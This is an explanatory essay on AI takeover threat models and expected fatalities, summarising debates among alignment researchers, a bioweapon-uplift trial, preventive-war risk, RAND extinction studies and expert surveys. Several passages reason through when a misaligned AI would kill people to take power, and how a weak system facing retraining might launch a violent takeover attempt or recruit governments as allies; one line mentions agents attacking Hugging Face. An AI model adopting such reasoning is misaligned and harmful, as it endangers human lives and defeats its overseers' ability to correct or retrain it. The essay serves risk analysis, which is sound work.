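An AI system might kill people to take or keep power. Greenblatt includes deaths from earlier failed attempts in this category. He expects weaker systems to kill a larger share of people, because a system far stronger than humanity could be confident of winning without doing so. Killing people could also backfire if the system needed human allies for a while.

An AI system could kill people through industrial expansion without aiming to harm them. A system with effectively all power might build factories, power plants and computers as fast as it could. The heat might boil the oceans, or the machines might take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone unless the system had some reason to keep people alive. Even if most AI systems did not pursue rapid growth, a single one that did could start it unless the others stopped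 it.

The remaining possibility is that the system actively wants to kill or alter people. Training data is full of material about humans, so training might give a system odd preferences about them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely because a system that reflected on its goals would probably settle on goals less specific than the condition of the people currently alive.

### Why sparing people would be cheap

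The main argument against near-certain death is that a victorious AI system would give up very little by keeping people alive. Such a system could eventually use the resources of many galaxies, and sparing people would mainly delay it in reaching them. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach, so a later start means fewer galaxies, but this happens over billions of years. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the system by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, so it would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could ever use.

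Comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describe how an AI system might keep people alive. The system could build at full speed until it could make shelters, pause to move people into them, and then resume. Preserving the Earth itself would require a longer delay, though probably less than a year, and would still take only about a billionth of the system's resources. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth.

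A very slight concern for people could therefore be enough for an AI to spare them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this case in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people collectively spend far more than that on things they hardly care about, including showing respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

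Survival under an AI system with only slight concern for people might be grim. The system could still destroy the oceans and the biosphere while people lived in shelters, with no say in what happened next.

### When slight concern is not enough

Greenblatt gives three conditions under which slight concern for people would not protect them from industrial expansion. One is that the system values resources now much more than resources later, so a month's delay might lose it more than a millionth of what it values. But such a system would also have less reason to take over, since a takeover takes time, and more reason to accept a deal.

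Competition is more worrying, because if several AI systems were racing for resources and could not coordinate, one that paused to protect people might lose much of its share to the others. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single system could quickly gain a decisive lead. Although Soares is the more pessimistic of the two, the takeover he describes would be safer for people in this respect, provided the winning system cares about them at all.

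An AI system might also neglect human survival if keeping people alive is only a tiny priority for it. A building firm may want the hedgehogs on a site to survive but still pour the concrete because nobody has the job of moving them. Greenblatt says human organisations almost never do well at tiny aims that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work, though he thinks an AI system running a vast industrial expansion might do better.

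Slight concern for people does much less to prevent killing during the takeover itself, because the system has far more at stake. If killing a billion people would raise its chance of success by one percentage point, doing so would be worth about 1% of everything the system stands to gain. That is ten million times the billionth it might set aside for human survival, so only a strong concern for people would outweigh it.

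It is unclear whether mass killing would help an AI system take over. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt notes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Other commenters object that coup leaders want a population to rule and worry about sanctions, whereas an AI system might need neither human subjects nor human trading partners. Greenblatt's better reply concerns *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario in which AI systems build up power gradually. He argues that killing many people at any early stage would only have risked a stronger response, and that by the end it made almost no difference to whether the systems won. This is persuasive for a system that can wait, but one that expects its developers to replace it next month, or a rival to move first, has to act sooner.

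### How the guesses combine

For industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that the system is at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, whatever the source of that motivation, and a 20% chance that slight motivation fails for one of the reasons above. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 70% chance that people are protected. He raises this a little because some systems might care a lot about keeping people alive and others might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

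| Cause | Chance that a large fraction die | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths from this cause | Total expected deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| Taking or keeping power | No figure | 5% | 25% | 34% |
| Active wish to harm people | 8% | 4% | About 6% | 48% |

Greenblatt's figures for taking or keeping power apply to cases where industrial expansion does not cause extinction. He gives no expected share for the wish to harm people, so the 6% is the midpoint of his other two figures. The last column is a rough calculation that treats the three causes as independent.

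The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds about 26 percentage points. The expected death toll is therefore 51% of people, or roughly half. He does not show how he reached the 35%, but multiplying the shares of people who survive each cause (70%, 75% and 94%) gives a survival rate of about 49%, which also implies that about 51% die.

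Most of the deaths come from industrial expansion and the takeover itself, and few come from a wish to harm people. The estimate for industrial expansion depends mostly on the 85% chance that AI systems care at least a little about people. Doubling the 20% chance that this slight motivation fails to protect people would still leave them protected about half the time. But one commenter on the notes put the chance of AI systems caring even a little at no more than 10–15%. Using 15% instead of 85% lowers the chance that people are protected to 12%, and industrial expansion would then kill a large fraction of humanity in nearly nine out of ten takeovers.

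Greenblatt has also changed his estimates. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later cut this to about 20%. He became more pessimistic again after publishing his notes, and in the comments there he put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at perhaps 35%. Axios quotes the complaint that people who offer odds of doom are "just giving you their gut feeling". The complaint is partly fair, but the breakdown at least shows which gut feeling the answer depends on.

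### Whether a superintelligence would care at all

Soares argues that an AI system that was truly indifferent to people would kill them. It could harvest the biosphere's energy as well as the Sun's, so the Sun's greater size would not protect people. Even if it left the biosphere alone, the Earth would freeze if it enclosed the Sun or took it apart. People might also build another superintelligence, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Horses survived the arrival of the car, in much smaller numbers, because some people like them, but an indifferent system would have no such reason to keep people alive.

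Christiano replies that these gains are real but tiny. He estimates that killing people would increase the system's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, and that burning the biosphere for fuel would account for a negligible part of that gain. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, adds that guarding against a rival superintelligence would take few resources, since running several superintelligent police per person would use little compared with feeding that person. With so little at stake for the system, even a faint preference for or against human survival would decide whether it kills people. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at around 50%, and he thinks Soares gives no good reason to raise it to 99%.

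Soares answered that his essay was only about complete indifference. He separately thinks that making a superintelligence care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving alignment entirely. He finds it moderately likely that a system would care about something resembling humans, but he expects it to replace humans with a version it likes better. People preserving a wilderness might likewise redesign it to reduce animal suffering, eliminating the original animals in the process.

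In a related exchange, Christiano argued that this misdescribes ordinary kindness, because someone who sees that a creature hates their help will usually try something else. He also pointed out that humans are the only example so far of a highly intelligent species, and that by his estimate they spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting weaker creatures. Soares doubted that humans are kind in quite this sense, but he was not sure he would put the chance that people end up dead above 90%.

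One example is weak evidence about minds in general, but better evidence about systems that learn from human writing and that companies train to be considerate. The same training could teach them only to seem considerate, however. Christiano concedes that kindness would disappear if training went on long enough in situations where it was a serious handicap.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky disputes the argument that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of the light by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to $77 of the $170 billion he attributes to the businessman Bernard Arnault, who does not give away $77 just because someone wants it. He also argues that people could not earn their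 sunlight, because a superintelligence could use it more productively.

Yudkowsky estimates that sparing people would take less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and Greenblatt estimates that it would take less than a billionth of everything the system could ever reach. They agree that a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing people, but disagree about whether it would want to. Yudkowsky says explicitly that his essay refutes only the claim that the sheer amount of resources available protects people. He argues separately that a superintelligence wouldn't care about them.

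Commenters on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* objected to its use of Arnault as an example. One put his charitable giving at about $100 million, or roughly 0.1% of his wealth, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another said the fairer comparison is with asking him not to take something you already own. In Yudkowsky's defence, rich people give to causes they have chosen, which doesn't help people they haven't thought of. The commenters' stronger objection is that the essay ignores Christiano, whose earlier comments never relied on the size of the solar system alone.

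A better objection to the argument that an AI would spare people because doing so takes few resources is that caring slightly about them may not be enough. A billionth of all reachable galaxies might still be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compares the choice to shopping for fruit. Someone who likes peaches a hundred times as much as apples buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. A system that weighed each use of resources this way would prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, but would always choose an extra galaxy over sparing people.

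Greenblatt replies that he means the kind of concern that leads a system to devote some share of its resources to what it cares about, however rich it becomes. He says that people often care in this way, and that even fairly strict utilitarians probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. This seems right about people, but we don't know whether reinforcement learning produces the same kind of concern, and we can't find out by calculating how many galaxies are at stake.

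Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident than Greenblatt or Christiano that an AI takeover would kill most people. On their book's website, they answer the question *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* by saying it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", although they say they did not mean the book's title to convey complete certainty.

### Payment from distant civilisations

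An AI system that cared nothing for people might still spare them if it expected someone else to give it something in return. For example, it might expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans or stored scans of them. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. The distant party might be a civilisation that kept control of its own AI and pitied those that had not.

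Soares accepts that aliens might buy human brain scans, but says that one version of the acausal argument has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely. Others in the discussion doubt that the highest bidder would want what people want, since it might prefer to keep people as frozen specimens or in a zoo. For such trades to prevent the killing, the AI would also have to care about them before it had finished killing people, and nobody can test whether it would.

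The estimate depends heavily on trade with distant civilisations. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt gives about a 35% chance that AI systems would care enough about people for their own sake to spare them. He gives a 75% chance that trade would be a sufficient incentive, provided the systems care about such trade and nobody offers more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, very close to his original 85%. Without trade, the 85% would fall to 35%, and the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people would rise from about 25% to about 70%. Elsewhere in the discussion, Greenblatt puts the chance of intrinsic concern closer to 50%, which would reduce that 70% to about 60%. Readers who dismiss trade with distant civilisations as too strange should therefore expect considerably more deaths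 than he does.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Levin, a commenter replying to Greenblatt, thinks that a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or almost everyone. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, so the system would either lose or have a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids also keep deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue system would calmly work out how much it would lose by sparing people, because today's models often misbehave erratically.

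The airliner comparison is weaker than the rest because passengers all suffer the same impact, while eight billion people live in very different places. Killing the last of them would be hard. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, according to Scientific American. But an AI that had kept control could then look for the survivors.

Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence leaves humanity extinct or reduced to a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He puts expected deaths given a takeover at around 89% of people, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

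Much of this gap may come from what each of them counts as a takeover. Levin's 89% follows if takeovers happen only in the first two groups, which make up 37% of the total, and if half of humanity dies on average in the second. The expected share of humanity killed in a takeover is then (29 + 4) / 37. But an AI could also take over while killing almost no one. If 20 of the other 63 percentage points were takeovers of that kind, the same calculation would give 33 / 57, or about 58%, which is not far from Greenblatt's estimate.

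Greenblatt doubts that the difference between 25% and 90% expected deaths should change what most people do about AI, and Christiano finds the risk unacceptable whether the chance of billions dying is 10%, 50% or 90%. Shulman thinks the difference matters because most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up controlling distant galaxies. He thinks telling them that death is almost certain could mislead them about what they care about most, and compares it to a climate activist saying that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill everyone.

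## Weapons, war between states and failed takeovers as routes to mass death

Millions of people could die because of AI even if no AI system took power. Someone could use AI to make a weapon, governments could go to war over AI, or a misaligned system could try to take over and fail. Nothing close to this has happened. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases for fatal incidents linked to AI, and the largest group was well over 30 crashes of self-driving or partly self-driving cars. About 15 incidents were military, but some of those involved no AI, and in almost all of them a human decided to attack. Estimates of anything larger have to rely on small experiments, the history of arms races and a good deal of argument.

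### Help with biological weapons

A common worry about misuse is that AI could give an untrained person the skills to make a dangerous virus. AI models already beat experts on some written tests of biology, but those tests don't show whether a beginner can keep cells alive in a dish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the methods, and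 the staff who graded the work did not know who had used AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three tasks at the core of the sequence. Nine successes are too few to show much about whether AI helped. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

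Some results suggested a modest benefit from AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect. They added this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight than one chosen in advance.

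Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Part of the skill is recognizing a healthy culture, which a video may teach better than text. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and beginners had no good way to notice.

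All this concerns models from mid-2025, now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues cite 2026 documents from OpenAI and Anthropic among their examples of strong performance on knowledge tests, but warn that such scores may overstate how much a model can help someone in a laboratory. They also warn against treating their own trial as a worst-case estimate. Newer tools built for biology make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and people are getting better at using AI. Neither the mid-2025 trial nor high test scores can settle how much help a 2026 model would give.

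The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials in secret, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. A real attacker would also have to turn a virus in a dish into an epidemic. But the participants were beginners, and people with training may be a greater concern. A trained biologist can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues give this as the reason AI has sped up the work of professional researchers while doing less for novices. If they are right, the same model might help a small group with one expert more than it would help a hundred amateurs.

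Attempts that almost always fail would still almost always fail after a 1.4-fold improvement. The improvement would matter more if AI also persuaded many more people that an attempt was worth making, but the trial did not measure that.

### Why a race could end in preventive war

A preventive war is one started by a side that expects to be weaker later. Governments have fought such wars before, and AI could give them an unusually strong reason to fight another. If one country's AI started to improve itself very quickly, its rivals might conclude that they had only months to act. Rendall and colleagues describe a nuclear version of this worry, in which superintelligence might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that nothing could get through. A country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent next year would have a reason to fight while it still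 had one. Its rival could promise not to exploit the advantage, but might not be able to make the promise believable.

The strength of a country's AI is also hard to measure. Governments can count a rival's bombers and missile silos by satellite, but they can do little more than estimate the size of its data centres, and experts disagree about how well even public tests measure an AI's ability. Two governments might therefore each expect to win. One might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. Armed forces tend to exaggerate in these conditions. In the 1950s Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead, first in bombers and then in missiles. Both beliefs were false, but according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), they contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. But uncertainty can sometimes make war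 less likely, because a government may hold back if it is unsure whether its own attack would work.

The AI Frontiers commentator considers this race more dangerous than earlier ones because leaders seem to think second place is worth nothing. China has deterred the United States for years with about 600 nuclear warheads, 16% of the American total of 3,700, but few leaders would feel safe with 16% of a rival's AI. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they note that much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies with an interest in it. But if Washington acts on that talk, China may feel compelled to start racing.

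AI could also leave leaders less time to decide what to do in a crisis. Nuclear commanders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to confirm that an attack is real and choose a response. New missiles that use AI to manoeuvre around sensors could cut this to less than ten minutes. In the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and later dropped them. Even with days to think, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*.

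People disagree about whether governments would let machines decide to launch nuclear weapons. Researchers at King's College London found that language models playing national leaders in simulated crises used nuclear weapons 95% of the time. The AI Frontiers commentator considers such studies a distraction, arguing that no leader would give up the most important decision of his life. A recent American law calls for a human to stay involved in nuclear decisions, and Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. Rendall and colleagues are less confident, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union built a system called the "dead hand" to automate launch decisions. The commentator's argument works well for a leader who trusts his own judgement and expects to be alive to use it, but a leader who fears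 that the first missiles will kill him might automate retaliation so that nobody could take the decision away from him.

### Why states might hold back

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American research organisation, wrote *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out the factors that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to the development of AGI. They are among the researchers most sceptical of this risk, while Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wrote a much-discussed paper on superintelligence and national security, are among the most worried.

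The newsletter Import AI summarises RAND's answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Many leaders do not yet believe in it. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make them unlikely to start a war over it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. It also predicts that China will monitor American projects closely and well, so this doubt could fade as the evidence changed. Warning governments about AI therefore involves a trade-off, because a minister who takes superintelligence seriously is more likely to guard against losing control of it but also more likely to consider bombing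 another country's project.

Nuclear deterrence is a more durable reason for restraint. The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and an attack by one on the other's homeland could bring a nuclear reply. Such an attack might also fail. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. Spies could probably not report a rival's progress reliably enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. These objections are aimed at a proposal to deter racing by threatening sabotage, but they apply equally to a government that intends to strike.

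In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This shows that armies regard data centres as targets, but neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, so it does not show that anyone would bomb the data centres of a nuclear power.

James Fearon questions the fear at the root of preventive war, that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state. In his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that the threatened state could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A submarine has a whole ocean to hide in, however intelligent the system looking for it is. Others add that spies would steal any breakthrough before it gave a lasting lead. Rendall and colleagues are not sure that people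 can judge such things at all, any more than gorillas could work out how humans might defeat them.

Fearon may well be right about submarines, and if governments agreed with him, the strongest motive for preventive war would disappear. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make a government quick to shoot in a crisis. Experts at RAND generally think AI is unlikely to cause a major war. RAND's newsletter describes an article by its researchers, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, and tells readers not to lose sleep. A deliberate attack to stop a rival's research does look unlikely, but it is harder to dismiss a war that begins over something else, such as Taiwan, and that neither side will end because each fears the other's AI.

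### Why a failed takeover could be bloodier than a successful one

Ryan Greenblatt thinks weaker systems would kill a larger share of people if they succeeded in taking over. Similar reasoning applies to systems too weak to succeed. They have fewer methods than a system that could rely on persuasion or gradually build influence, and some of the methods left to them may work only by causing enough damage to stop people from responding.

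A weak system may also be short of time. Suppose its developers plan to retrain it next month, and it expects only a 2% chance of achieving its goal if it does nothing. A violent attempt would raise this to 10%. If the system cares about nothing except its goal, it will make the attempt, although it expects to fail nine times out of ten. Each failure could kill a great many people, even if humans stayed in charge. A system with a 99% chance of winning quietly would have almost nothing to gain from violence. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the most dangerous period could come before AI is strong enough to win.

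People would also cause some of the damage themselves while trying to stop a rogue AI system. The obvious response is to shut down the computers it runs on, but by then hospitals, food distribution and the power grid may depend on the same computers. In 2015 Russian military hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. A blackout that killed millions would have to cover whole countries and last for weeks. Hackers have never caused one that severe, but a government might do so deliberately to cut off an AI system's power.

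A losing system could also look for human allies. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI might send copies of its own code, with engineering instructions, to governments that have little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. The result would be a war between states with a misaligned system on one side. The AI might also start a war unintentionally, if a government blamed another state for the AI's attack.

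Several AI systems fighting one another could be even worse. If two of them were evenly matched, neither could spare a power station or port that the other was using without risking defeat, even if both cared slightly about people. Systems on the human side might help less than their owners hoped. Rendall and colleagues warn that an aligned system might not stay aligned if it had to compete with powerful misaligned ones. Armies have no experience of such a contest, and the AI Frontiers commentator expects military AI systems to meet for the first time in a real crisis, where miscalculation is almost certain.

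The best reason to expect fewer deaths is that a weak AI system needs people to run the power stations, repair the servers and make the chips. RAND researchers, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, say that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". A system that understood this would try not to kill that many people, but it might still kill several million, since the power grid could survive such a loss. It might also misjudge what would happen. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted on a false belief about how OpenAI would grade them. A takeover attempt based on an equally false belief could kill people without advancing the system's goal.

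### What it would take to kill everyone

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) examined whether AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would want to. It did not count catastrophes that left survivors. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, led the study with an engineer and a mathematician, and he describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team set out to disprove its own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

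| Scenario | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war with every existing warhead | They found no plausible way | Too few weapons to reach everyone or ruin all farmland |
| Engineered pandemic | They could not rule it out | Remote communities would isolate themselves |
| Deliberate extreme warming | Yes, in principle | Someone would have to make vast amounts of gas in secret |

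Vermeer thinks that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Such a war would still be one of the worst disasters in history. But a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species, so a disaster could kill more than 99.99% of people without causing extinction.

Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. But far stronger greenhouse gases exist, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The RAND team regarded this as a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, but could not see what AI would add, since humans could do it by themselves.

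To succeed in any of these scenarios, an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, keep running without human maintenance, and persuade or deceive people into helping it while it hid what it was doing. The aim matters because each plan would need follow-up. After a pandemic had killed nearly everyone, for example, the AI would still have to find the survivors on islands and in the far north. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without intending to.

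The study is more convincing about the obstacles to human extinction than about what a superintelligence could not do. Three people examined three kinds of disaster, and a much more intelligent system might think of a fourth. That objection would apply to any reassuring result, because a study cannot test a method that nobody has thought of. A more specific objection is that RAND left out industrial expansion, which Greenblatt considers the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover and which does not require any AI to want people dead. RAND's conclusion that extinction would have to be deliberate therefore holds only for the three scenarios it studied.

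A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that the obstacles would matter little once people had lost control. A system in charge could order some people to kill others, or have them build weapons under a false pretext, and it could take as long as it needed to find the survivors. This seems right, but it supports the distinction between takeover and the routes described here, because a terrorist, a government at war or an AI system that is losing does not have unlimited time.

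RAND started with weapons and asked whether they could kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) instead starts with a failure, such as misuse or a misaligned system, and lists what else would have to go wrong. The failure must have serious effects in the real world and spread widely, and attempts to stop it must fail. The result must be a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole, and people must then be unable to survive or recover. Each step needs its own evidence, so showing that AI could start a disaster does not establish the later steps. The paper gives no probability for the whole sequence.

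They propose thinking about prevention in terms of a capability–control gap, the difference between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt. At time t, the gap is G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t). They acknowledge that nobody has a unit for either quantity, so the formula cannot yield a number. The gap may also widen without harm if the safeguards had plenty of margin, or already be too wide even if it stays constant.

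Sienicki and Sienicki say that catastrophe needs no hostile intention, which seems to contradict RAND. They differ largely because Sienicki and Sienicki count more than extinction. They include permanent disempowerment and a permanent collapse of civilisation, and people could cause either through carelessness or competition. By their definition, a nuclear war that left a billion people alive could still be existential if the survivors could never rebuild. Their view of extinction itself is close to RAND's, since they also hold that anyone who predicts it must explain why scattered populations would fail to adapt. RAND accepts that a collapse would leave survivors more exposed to the next natural disaster, so a war that did not end humanity could still make later extinction more likely.

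The obstacles may also weaken with time. An AI currently cannot keep running without people to maintain it, but according to another RAND paper, millions of robots may one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Vermeer thinks the benefits of AI matter too much to give up for so uncertain a danger, so he does not conclude that people should stop developing it. He recommends research on AI safety along with fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics. The last three would reduce the risk of extinction even if no AI ever tried to cause it.

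## How likely experts and forecasters think these outcomes are

Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI range from about one in a thousand to near certainty, but they often cover different outcomes and periods. Some give the chance that everyone dies, and others the chance that a tenth of humanity dies or that people permanently lose control. Some cover the period to 2030 or 2100, and others have no deadline. Neither RAND nor Sienicki and Sienicki estimates the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

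### How one person can give three numbers

In an April 2023 post called *My views on "doom"*, Paul Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. He also gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly damaged its future by then.

The first two numbers are close but cover different events. Of the 20% chance that most people die, 11 percentage points came from takeovers and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. So he thought most people would die in only about half of takeovers. The 46% adds up the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without one, and 15% for futures ruined in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia. His "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability of disaster, was therefore 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which outcomes count as disaster.

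An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how such estimates combine into expected deaths. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a takeover that kills half of humanity on average, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate. Suppose there is also a 2% chance of some other event that kills 10% of people. Expected deaths are then

0.10 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.052,

or 5.2% of humanity. The takeover contributes 5 of those 5.2 percentage points. Even if the other event were five times as likely, it would contribute only one.

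Many surveys instead ask for the chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies, which can't be converted into expected deaths. If every takeover in the example killed exactly half of humanity, the chance of losing at least a tenth would be 12%, assuming the two events never coincide. If half of takeovers killed everyone and the rest killed no one, expected deaths would be the same, but the chance would be 7%.

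### What AI researchers answer

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who have published at leading AI conferences since 2016. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) received answers from 2,778 researchers and worded the question about extinction in three ways.

| What AI would cause or lead to, as asked in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
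| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The estimates in the third row are higher than those in the first, which is inconsistent because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome in the first row. Different people answered each version of the question, so the inconsistency doesn't mean that any individual contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine. The 100-year limit made little difference, and a commenter on *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition* thought it far-fetched that much of the risk lay more than 100 years away.

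Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on which of these versions they saw. A separate question asked how good or bad the long-run effects of AI would be, with human extinction as an example of "extremely bad", and 38% gave that category at least a 10% chance.

AI Impacts collected its next wave of responses in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The median answer to the general question doubled to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), while the mean rose only to 18.3%. The doubling overstates the shift in opinion. People favor round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a fairly small group changes its mind. With the three wordings pooled, 51% of researchers now gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

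AI researchers who gave these answers may still worry more about other risks. In the same wave, 46% thought powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for false information such as deepfakes. Portfolio also mentions a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. It is a little surprising, but not inconsistent, for someone to give extinction a 10% chance and name another worry first.

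Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction promotes the idea. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. The question's wording clearly matters, but every wording used in 2023 produced a median of at least 5%.

### What forecasters answer

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, brought together experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as Ezra Karger of the institute explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance that AI would cause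 a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction, figures that The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) also reports. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction.

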